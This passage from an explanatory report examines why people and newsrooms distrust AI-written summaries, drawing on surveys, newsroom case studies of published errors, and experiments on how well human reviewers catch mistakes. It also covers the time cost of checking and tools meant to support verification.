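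| Concern about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others might judge them | 3% | 11% |

Three quarters of American adults who don't use chatbots cite inaccuracy as a reason, but it ranks third among the major reasons. Since 51% of adults don't use chatbots, about 23% of all American adults avoid them and cite inaccuracy as a major reason. Removing every hallucination would not lead all of them to use chatbots, because many also lack interest or worry about privacy.

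Some distrust may also come from expecting errors rather than seeing them. Non-users trust chatbots much less than users do, although users have had far more chances to encounter a hallucination. News reports and other people's experiences may have shaped the non-users' opinions. In the label experiments, too, the label reduced trust without showing anyone an error. Wang and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a program less than a person. That tendency is stronger when people have a program's past mistakes in mind, so earlier errors could still be part of the cause.

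People can disapprove of AI in general and still believe its answers. Americans under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Yet 72% of Americans under 30 read AI search summaries, compared with 60% of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). In the six-country survey, younger people also trusted AI answers slightly more than older people did.

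Errors alone also don't easily explain national differences in trust. In the Reuters Institute survey, more people in the UK distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it, while the reverse was true in the other five countries. The product is largely the same everywhere, and there is no obvious reason it should be least accurate for British users.

Fear for jobs is harder to assess because Gottfried and colleagues did not include it among the five reasons and the label experiments did not measure it. This fear might affect whether people pay for AI-assisted news more than whether they believe it. In the study of notices, 12 of the 34 participants cited AI use as a reason not to subscribe. One said that if an outlet made most of its material with AI, "I can just get the news myself". That objection concerns value for money and would remain even if every article were accurate.

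An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same set of summaries, pointing out a hallucination to a randomly chosen half, and measuring everyone's trust before and after. It would also need to record their views on AI and jobs beforehand. None of these surveys and experiments did this, so how much hallucination affects trust remains unknown. The evidence shows that distrust can arise without a visible error, and that many people accept summaries without checking them for errors.

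## How distrust shapes the use of AI in newsrooms and other content work

A publisher has more to lose from a bad summary than most readers do, because the summary appears under its name. Many newsrooms therefore use AI for some tasks but not others. Fear of errors partly determines which tasks they allow, but professional pride, money and jobs also matter.

### Which tasks journalists give to AI

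The most detailed figures come from the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, a survey of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. It defined AI broadly, so the figures include older kinds of automation. Among those surveyed, 56% used AI at work at least once a week and 16% never did.

| Task | Journalists who use AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
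| Transcription or captions | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Checking grammar or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Generating ideas | 16% |
| Writing parts of articles, such as headlines | 16% |
| Checking facts or sources | 12% |
| Writing first drafts | 10% |
| Creating still images | 6% |
| Creating video | 2% |

The researchers suggest that language tasks lead the list because errors worry journalists less there than in fact-checking or breaking news. That explanation fits the top of the table, since a reporter can replay a recording to check a doubtful line in a transcript, but it fits the lower rows less well. About as many journalists use AI to check facts as to write first drafts, although a mistake in fact-checking defeats the purpose of the task. Images are near the bottom because a realistic picture of an event nobody photographed would deceive readers even if every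 detail were plausible. Some publishers, including the *New York Times*, have ruled such pictures out.

The percentages also cover journalists in all jobs. Few of them make videos, so a low figure for video work can mean that they distrust AI or that someone else does the work.

Some use of AI is hidden. When asked in general terms how often they worked with AI, 36% of the journalists surveyed answered "never", but only 16% did once they saw a list of specific tasks. Many had probably forgotten about a transcription program or hadn't thought of it as AI. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists used AI for themselves, but only eighth among those they had seen it used for at their outlet. The researchers think some people may not want to tell their colleagues, and embarrassment may be part of the reason.

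Newsrooms had adopted AI more slowly than individual journalists. Of the journalists who could answer, 40% said their newsroom had not built AI into its processes, about 45% called the integration "limited", and 4% called it extensive or full. Far more expected their outlet's use of AI to grow than to shrink.

### Whether use lowers concern

More than half of the journalists were "extremely concerned" that AI would harm public trust in journalism (60%), the value of accuracy (57%) and the originality of what they publish (54%). Those who used AI every day were considerably less concerned. They were about as likely to see AI as a large opportunity for journalism (45%) as a large threat (48%), while among all journalists 62% saw a large threat and 15% a large opportunity.

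The Reuters Institute takes this as a sign of how much using a technology shapes attitudes to it. But as with trust among chatbot users, the causation could be reversed, because people who worry less may use AI more.

An example shows how strong this second effect could be. Suppose that 60 of every 100 journalists are extremely concerned, and that 3 of those 60 use AI daily, compared with 8 of the other 40. That makes 11 daily users in 100, the share the survey found with its general question. Only 27% of the daily users are extremely concerned (3 of 11), compared with 64% of everyone else (57 of 89), although using AI has not changed anyone's mind. (The split of 3 and 8 is invented.)

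Seniority could also explain the pattern. Among journalists with the most managerial authority, 18% used AI daily, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility. Senior staff often choose the tools and have a stake in their success, and they presumably spend less time correcting the output.

Journalists who did well on six true-or-false questions about AI were more concerned than the others, which counts against the idea that concern comes from ignorance. But the questions covered theory, such as whether deep learning is a type of machine learning, and someone can know that without ever having checked a summary. To find out whether using AI lowers concern, researchers would have to question the same journalists before and after they began to use it, and ideally would give a tool to a randomly chosen half.

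### Why journalists disagree about summarising

Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, report interviews with 21 local journalists in western Germany in the summer of 2025. Ten used AI to summarise, and ten warned that its errors and hallucinations could damage their credibility or their readers' trust. Five did both, so distrust had not stopped them from using AI for summaries, though it probably affected how they used it. Two others said that most AI summaries of articles contained factual errors that took time to fix. Interviews like these can show how journalists decide whether to use AI, but not how common each view is.

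The journalists were more relaxed about using AI for headlines. One said that colleagues praised his headlines, but that ChatGPT deserved the credit. A headline is short, and a reporter who knows the story can judge it quickly.

Much of the caution applied to other sources as well as AI. One reporter told Cifliku and Heuer that he could not fully trust police figures either, because the police are human and his name appears on the article. For someone with that attitude, a language model is one more source to verify. Five of the 21 said that verification could cancel out the time saved, which one called an "efficiency trap".

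Journalists may also object to machine summaries for reasons that would remain even if every summary were faithful. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers at Dutch news organisations between May and August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. One technology journalist described feeding a 30-page report to a model and asking for a summary. He thought this handed the journalist's own work to the machine: "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents." Another journalist in the study was happy to paste in links and get a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine.

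The two wanted different things from a summary. The first saw summarising as the way a reporter comes to understand a document, including what is odd about it or missing from it. The second needed to catch up on events. A better model would make the second's recap safer but would not resolve the first's objection. The first also feared errors, so his case doesn't show that this objection alone would keep a journalist from using AI.

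Dodds and colleagues call the Dutch approach "controlled change". Newsrooms wrote guidelines they expected to revise, tested tools in small groups, and judged what the tools could and could not do. One editor-in-chief said, "We want to be right, we want to be careful. Fast is second." The sample included editors and innovation managers, who have reason to describe the process as under control. The hidden AI use in the British survey suggests the control may be looser in practice.

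### Bloomberg keeps its summaries

Some publishers have shown readers AI summaries and accepted some errors. Bloomberg News introduced them in January 2025, as short lists of main points at the top of most stories. By the end of March, the *New York Times* had reported factual errors on at least three dozen Bloomberg article pages, according to *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) searched independently and found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary. One of those summaries wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Another failed to attribute a claim about when new tariffs would begin.

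Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards, but at its scale a 1% failure rate could still mean many bad summaries. The company publishes about 5,000 stories a day, according to Press Gazette. If only 1,000 of them had a summary, 1% would be 10 bad summaries a day, or about 600 in two months. The known corrections number a few dozen. The published figures don't show whether this is because the true failure rate was well below 1%, because staff removed most of the bad summaries before publication, or because nobody noticed them.

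The company also said that journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared. Staff told Darcy that they could not stop the system from publishing errors.

Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, later said that customers liked the summaries because they could quickly see what a story was about. His journalists were much more suspicious. He attributed this to a worry that people would read the summary and skip the story, rather than to concerns about accuracy. A perfectly faithful summary would make skipping more likely, since readers would have less reason to continue to the story.

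### Summaries that took as long to check as to write

The *Financial Times* began more cautiously, with summaries for a single newsletter and one type of article. Lohn, then the paper's product director for AI, describes the trial in *Building the AI playground*. The hardest part was writing a prompt that captured an editor's judgement about which points matter most and how to sound like both the editor and the paper. After more than six weeks the system worked, but editors needed about as long to review its drafts as to write summaries themselves.

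Lohn doesn't report how many of the drafts contained errors. Even if few did, editors would have had to check them all. This kind of distrust adds work even when editors aren't hostile to AI.

The paper then built a tool that let staff test their own ideas on its articles. Summaries and other texts based on a single article came out far better than those based on several, such as timelines and obituaries, where conflicting or loosely connected material confused the model. Lohn found three kinds of use most promising:

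- pointing out possible errors, bias or facts that need checking
- writing text for machines, such as the descriptions that search engines use
- providing a starting point for a person, such as a question to open a readers' discussion

In the first and third cases, a person decides what to do with the output, and in the second, few readers ever see it. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) found a similar split. Some tools were good enough at summarising meetings, but for research the results were "a disaster". For both newsrooms, AI did better when it was given the source than when it had to find or combine sources.

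When the *Financial Times* does show AI output to readers, it uses a more prominent label if there was less human oversight, according to *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025). Lohn and Simon interviewed 12 people at the paper, mostly managers and senior specialists. Lohn was still responsible for AI products there, so this is an insider's account.

The *Wall Street Journal* also publishes AI summaries, as three bullet points headed "Key Points". *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2025) describes a button marked "What's this?" that explains how the summaries were made. The newspaper's policy requires a journalist to review any work with AI input before publication.

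### Errors that came in through research

Several errors in 2026 came from using AI for research, which newsrooms often treat as safer than using it for writing because a person handles the output before it reaches readers. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases for Press Gazette in *AI in journalism*.

In May the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* suspended a journalist over an article with invented quotations and experts. The newspaper's rules banned using AI to write articles but allowed it for research or summaries. The journalist had meant to use AI to summarise expert quotations from an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool never received that article and made up quotations instead. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotations.

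The *New York Times* falsely quoted the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The newspaper issued a correction more than two weeks later.

A reporter at the technology site *Ars Technica* used AI to help extract exact quotations from a blog post and ended up with paraphrases, which he printed as quotations. The site dismissed him. Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, worked from AI summaries of reports when writing his blog on journalism. Another journalist could not verify quotations in 15 of the blog's 53 posts.

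In at least three of these cases, an article presented a summary or paraphrase as a direct quotation. Some of the summaries might have been good enough as private notes. *Ars Technica* has since forbidden its staff to use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. This rule is much stricter than a ban on AI writing, and it prohibits some of the research uses that *Berlingske* had allowed.

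Tobitt's list can't show how common such errors are. It is a collection of scandals, many of them about fake authors rather than false summaries, and it leaves out both the uses that went well and the mistakes journalists make without AI. One early entry does include a total, for the technology site CNET, which in January 2023 corrected 41 of 77 short financial explainers (53%) that its editors had produced from AI drafts. Some corrections were minor, such as an incomplete company name. CNET paused the project.

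### A regulator and an encyclopedia

Organisations that don't face a newspaper's deadlines or depend on clicks have also had to decide whether to trust AI summaries. Early in 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had Amazon test whether a language model could summarise documents for its staff. The model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, with instructions to look for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation. Staff summarised the same submissions.

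Assessors who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the AI ones 47%. The AI summaries often missed the emphasis and context that made a passage relevant. The assessors thought such summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them against the originals.

The blind marking is a major strength of the trial because it makes prejudice against AI an unlikely explanation for the gap. However, the trial used only five documents, and its model, Llama 2, is several generations behind those of 2026. The result explains why a cautious agency might have held back in 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether one should hold back now.

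In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week test of AI summaries at the top of articles, for readers who opted in. The summaries were meant to make difficult articles easier to understand, and each would carry a yellow label marking it as "unverified". The foundation paused the test within days because volunteer editors strongly objected.

Many Wikipedia editors feared that errors in the AI summaries would damage the site's reputation for reliability. They also objected to where the summaries would appear. A Wikipedia article already opens with a summary that any editor can correct or challenge, and the AI summaries would have appeared above it without going through that process. An "unverified" label could have warned readers, but unchecked text would still have held the most prominent place on a site whose rules require sources.

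The volunteers were unpaid, so fear of losing their jobs can't explain their reaction. They may still have wanted to protect their role, like the Dutch journalist who thought summarising was his job. Since the test never ran, the pause is evidence of distrust but not of how often the summaries were wrong.

### Cost, skills, law, culture and jobs

Concerns about accuracy explain fairly well which tasks newsrooms give to AI, but less well why overall adoption has been slow, since that has several other plausible explanations.

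The gains from using AI in newsrooms may be small. At a meeting of newsroom leaders described by Fortune (2025), editors used AI to write headlines for search engines, translate, summarise documents and turn press releases into short articles. Most wanted people to monitor accuracy. Fortune considered these good uses with a modest effect, mainly making existing work more efficient. In the British survey, frequent users of AI were more likely than others to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Checking AI output may have added to those tasks, though people with more such tasks may also turn to AI more often. The gains depend partly on accuracy, because a more reliable tool would need less checking and save more time.

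Lack of skill also limits the use of AI, and it is less closely tied to distrust. Only 32% of the British journalists said their outlet offered training in AI. The figure was 50% at outlets in a larger group, compared with 14% at independent ones. Several of the German local journalists said they would avoid a task that involved analysing crime data because they did not know how to begin, so they never reached the question of whether to trust the AI.

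However, training does not seem to be enough to get AI into newsrooms. Publicly owned British outlets were about twice as likely as commercial ones to provide AI training (57% against 29%) and much more likely to have rules on AI, but their journalists were less likely to report even limited integration of it. Public broadcasters face closer scrutiny of their mistakes, which may make them both better prepared for AI and slower to adopt it.

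Legal risk concerns news organisations more than individual journalists. Only 25% of the British journalists were extremely concerned about exposing personal data, the lowest figure for any concern in the survey, but 43% said their outlet had rules on data privacy and security. Some German newsrooms were adopting internal systems to keep their data secure. Other legal worries are about accuracy, since a publisher can be liable for a false statement whether a person or an AI wrote it.

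The influence of newsroom culture on AI use is clearest when nobody alleges an error. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* added a note to an opinion article because its author, a Harvard professor, had used AI to condense a longer draft before submitting it. The FT's code forbids AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* defended a column that an investor had written with AI, saying it expressed his genuine opinion. Tobitt reports no factual mistake in either piece. The two newspapers disagreed about what an author may delegate to AI, and a lower hallucination rate would not settle that disagreement.

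Individual journalists set similar limits. One told CJR that AI increased their productivity but that they would never write with it, even for formulaic stories, because readers should know that a person was helping them make informed decisions.

Fear for jobs is the hardest cause to weigh. The British survey asked about seven possible harms to journalism's values, content, audience and privacy, so its results don't show how fear of job losses compares with concern about errors. The fear has some basis. One publishing executive expected AI to reduce headcount by a few people a year, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, while Reuters said it would reinvest in gathering news. Some of the German journalists also worried that Google's summaries were taking away the readers who pay for their work.

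At McClatchy, an American newspaper group, concerns about errors and about work have become hard to separate. Its AI tool rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences, and the company told the union at the *Sacramento Bee* that this would leave more time for original reporting. In April 2026 the tool produced an article about sexual assault allegations against a politician in which one sentence mixed up different accusers' experiences, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters whose work the article drew on had reviewed it and missed the mistake. McClatchy removed the sentence without publishing a correction and said an editor had found the attribution unclear.

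Because of the tool, those reporters also had to check their own reporting for errors they had not made. CJR reports that unions at several American news organisations are fighting for contracts that set terms for the use of AI. A contract that required a journalist to approve every AI summary would both reduce the risk of errors and protect journalists' work, so support for such a rule doesn't show which of the two its supporters care about more.

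## Whether human checking catches the errors

Most newsrooms respond to hallucination by requiring a person to review AI output before publication. The rule protects readers only if reviewers find the errors, and reviewing can take up much of the time the summaries were supposed to save. At McClatchy, reporters reviewed the article that mixed up different accusers' experiences and missed the mistake.

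### What a review costs

An AI summariser saves an editor time only if:

writing time > checking time + error rate × repair time

Suppose an editor needs 10 minutes to write a summary, 6 minutes to check a machine's draft against the source, and 8 minutes to repair a bad draft, and that 10% of drafts contain an error. These figures are illustrative, as are the other worked examples below. Each machine summary then takes the editor an average of 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8 minutes, which saves 3.2 minutes.

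Checking takes 6 of the 6.8 minutes, so a more accurate summariser would not save much more time. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the total only to 6.08 minutes. The *Financial Times* had this problem with its first machine-written summaries, which editors took about as long to review as to write themselves.

The formula assumes that the editor finds and repairs every error. An editor who skims each draft in 2 minutes and finds a fifth of the errors spends only 2 + 0.02 × 8 = 2.16 minutes per summary. A newsroom that judged its use of AI by time saved would rate this editor highly.

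The errors that reviewers miss reach readers:

errors published = number of summaries × error rate × share missed

If a newsroom produces 1,000 summaries, 5% of them contain errors and editors catch 80% of those, it publishes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 bad summaries instead of 50. A second check by equally good editors would leave 2 if what they missed were independent of what the first editors missed. But an error that looks plausible to one editor probably looks plausible to the next, so the second check would probably catch fewer than 8 of the remaining 10.

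Some measurements come from medicine, where doctors review notes that software has drafted. *For the record*, a review of research on such notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, checking fixed about 88% of the faulty ones but left a clinically significant error in one note in 13. Misheard words may be easier to spot than a summariser's mistakes. Omissions again seem especially hard to find. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

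People can misjudge how much time they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In live trials, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened.

### Why rarer errors need not make checking cheaper

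An editor doesn't know in advance which summaries are bad, and so has to check them all. At 6 minutes each, 1,000 summaries take 100 hours to check, whatever the error rate. If editors catch 80% of the errors, the cost of finding each one is:

| Error rate | Bad summaries in 1,000 | Found by editors | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 12.5 hours |
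| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 125 hours |

As summarisers improve, a newsroom that checks every summary pays more for each error it finds. At some point it makes sense to check only the summaries in which a mistake would do serious harm. Automatic detectors can narrow the search, but when errors are rare, most of their alarms are false.

Editors may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Someone who checks 80 summaries a day would see four bad ones at an error rate of 5%, but fewer than one at 1%. After a week of nearly perfect drafts, it would be natural to read less carefully. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2% while the share of errors that editors caught fell from 80% to 50%, the newsroom would still publish 10 bad summaries for every 1,000 drafted.

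Errors in real summaries can be rare and hard to see. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a language model to label the sentences in news summaries written by AI browsers. The model labelled 2.5% as contradicting the article and 14.7% as impossible to verify from it. A human annotator found similar rates in a sample. At 2.5%, an editor would read about 40 sentences for every contradiction.

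More than half of the contradictions were attribution errors, which often arose when a summary combined the statements of two speakers. For the first Harwick item, such a summary might read, "Tom Birch and Ana Reyes said the town could not afford the repairs and the nearest other pool was 14 miles away." An editor who searched the article for each name and claim would find them all and might approve the sentence.

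### Journalists who filmed the AI's mistakes

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) recorded which problems got past the first person to check AI output. They followed a small university newsroom for 14 weeks as five journalism students turned local news articles into short TikTok videos. One of the researchers, a faculty member, acted as editor.

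The students could use ReelFramer, a tool based on GPT-4. It condensed an article into a few key facts, suggested characters who could act out the story, and wrote a script. At each step, the student could accept the suggestion, edit it or ask for another. The student then filmed the reel and showed it to the editor at a weekly meeting.

The students made 26 reels, 20 of them with the tool, and the editor published 16. For the first version of each reel, the researchers recorded every issue and whether the AI or the student had introduced it. Major issues required refilming the whole reel, and minor ones required refilming part of it.

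| | Introduced by the AI | Introduced by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Major issues | 11 | 4 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 4 |

The students accepted all 26 of the AI's faults. They had to speak the words on camera, so they could not have overlooked them. When asked why they had kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

Few of these faults were hallucinations. Of the 11 major faults, four were an overly positive tone that made the news sound like an advertisement, two were a lack of facts, and the rest were excessive length, wordiness, an unclear story and an abrupt opening. So the study is better evidence that people accept weak AI text than that they accept false statements. However, a reel with too few facts has the same fault as a summary that omits something important.

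The AI introduced 26 of the 34 faults, or 76%, but the students had used it for 77% of the reels, so the table also doesn't show that it wrote worse scripts than they did. The students typically rewrote about half of each script, and nobody counted the faults they removed, so the table can't show what share of the AI's faults they missed. The editor decided who had introduced each fault, and attributed any incorrect information in an AI-drafted script to the AI, even if a student had edited the script afterwards.

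Wang and colleagues suggest that the students deferred to the tool because they were trained in journalism but new to making news reels. Two professional television journalists in a shorter study also accepted poor suggestions. The students improved with practice and criticism. Every student's first reel needed major changes, but some later ones needed none. The second check was essential because the editor caught faults that the people closest to the work had let through.

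### Checking a summary from memory

Sometimes the reviewer was present at the event and checks the summary against memory, as a reporter might after a council meeting or a police officer after an incident. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a faulty summary can change what people remember in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that first measured how faulty machine-written summaries are. The researchers used two animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips were almost identical, but one junction had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to invent nothing.

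Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Some added pedestrians or vehicles that were not in the clip.

These results don't give a general error rate, because the test used only two clips and one prompt, and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model. The prompt also required at least 300 words about a 25-second clip, which may have encouraged padding. The models also had to interpret moving images, so their summaries probably contain perceptual errors that a summary of a written article would not.

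The second part was an experiment with 331 people, 328 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

| Summary they read | Remembered the right sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |

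The researchers themselves put the wrong sign into the misleading summaries, so the experiment tested a deliberate swap of one detail, not the mistakes the models had made. It also does not show what happens when a summary omits the collision.

The gap of 38.8 points probably combines two effects, because an accurate summary can remind people of the sign and a misleading one can deceive them. If people who read nothing about the sign would have scored 65%, for example, the accurate summary would have added about 19 points and the misleading one removed about 20. Some people may also have answered wrongly because they trusted the summary over their own correct memory of the sign. People had not forgotten the whole clip, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether it took place in daytime or at night.

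The effect also occurs without AI. Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues reported it in 1978, in experiments that also used a car, a pedestrian and the two road signs. Sim and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the summary and others that AI had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the stated author made no difference, and that people who trusted AI less were no less affected. Labelling the summary as AI-written would therefore not have helped these readers.

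Actively looking for errors may help a little. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, reports that errors distorted people's memory and perceptions of the incident. Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

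Sim and colleagues conclude that AI's mistakes can distort the memory of the people expected to correct them. This conclusion is well supported for reviewers who work from memory. It applies much less to editors who have the source open, because the study's participants could not rewatch the clip. Even a reporter who attended a meeting should therefore check a summary of it against the recording or the notes.

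A summary can still influence readers who have the source at hand. In *First Impressions* (2026), people had both an AI summary and the user reviews it was based on. They mostly said they relied on the reviews, and they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it as such. Unlike editors, they were not looking for errors, but the result suggests that scepticism alone is not a reliable defence.

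### Strain on editors

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026), Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom still regarded human oversight as its main safeguard, but several interviewees described strain or doubted how well it worked.

Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, said her colleagues now examine AI-assisted work with a "fine-tooth comb", including material they would otherwise have published comfortably. This was tiring them, so Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output staff are expected to review. The limit should help editors check carefully, but it also reduces the extra output that AI makes possible.

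Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, worried about middle managers because she had to ask them to take on AI governance in addition to daily production and the quality of stories.

EU law may add to the pressure on publishers to record a review, whether or not it is thorough. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, the responsible AI officer at Czech Television, doubts how well this exemption will work in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told Sharma.

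These interviews suggest that the share of errors editors miss depends on workload as well as skill, but they don't measure how many errors tired editors miss. Newsrooms are also under pressure to work fast. In a survey of 448 newsrooms that Sharma cites, efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success.

One alternative is to look for patterns across many outputs. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, pointed out that it takes something like 10,000 translations, not one, to tell whether a system favours male pronouns. Summaries should be similar. A missing "might" looks like an editor's choice until it turns up in hundreds of summaries, as a pattern that engineers could correct. This approach finds systematic faults, but it would not stop an isolated false quotation from reaching readers. Sharma concludes that newsrooms should design systems that don't depend on people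 catching every error.

### Aids to checking

If checking takes most of the time, a tool that makes it faster could save more time than a better summariser. One such tool links each phrase of a summary to the passage it came from. In a usability study, *Traceable Text* (2024) found that these links helped readers answer questions about a summary and its source faster and more accurately. The gain in accuracy was greatest when the summary contained hallucinations. The study used only one kind of source text and a narrow type of question.

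ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM attach citations to their answers. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation gives access to the source but doesn't show which statements are most likely to be wrong, and that the user still has to judge whether the source supports them. The paper proposes a tool that directs the user to passages that may be wrong. An editor who relied on it would save time but would probably miss errors it failed to mark.

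*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for judging AI-generated answers. In the study, 162 members of the American public each judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, on points such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false versions that the researchers had a model write. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

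| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but the AI explanation made people significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. The last row estimates by how much, using the two rows above it:

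share of wrong answers accepted = (share accepted − share of judgements correct + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the AI explanation, this gives a miss rate of (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors people miss, which can also happen with automatic checkers. If editors missed errors at these rates, they would publish about 13 of the 50 bad summaries in the earlier example when given the full article, 10 when given the paragraphs and 30 when given the explanation.

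The explanations may have done unusual harm because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one. They told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model that gave the case for and against might mislead people less. Professional editors would have more reason to be careful than the participants did, but they would usually face an error rate far below 30%.

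The three paragraphs worked less well for the answers most like summaries, although they look like the best compromise in the table. When an answer was a list or combined several points, people with the full article were the most accurate. Their lead over the group with AI explanations was statistically significant, but their lead over the group with paragraphs could have been chance.

Links and extracted paragraphs are also less likely to reveal omissions, because they start from what the summary contains. If a summary gave only the first half of Tom Birch's sentence about keeping the pool open, a link would lead to his words and confirm that half. Some readers in the *Traceable Text* study instead worked from the source to the summary, which gives an editor a better chance of noticing an omission.
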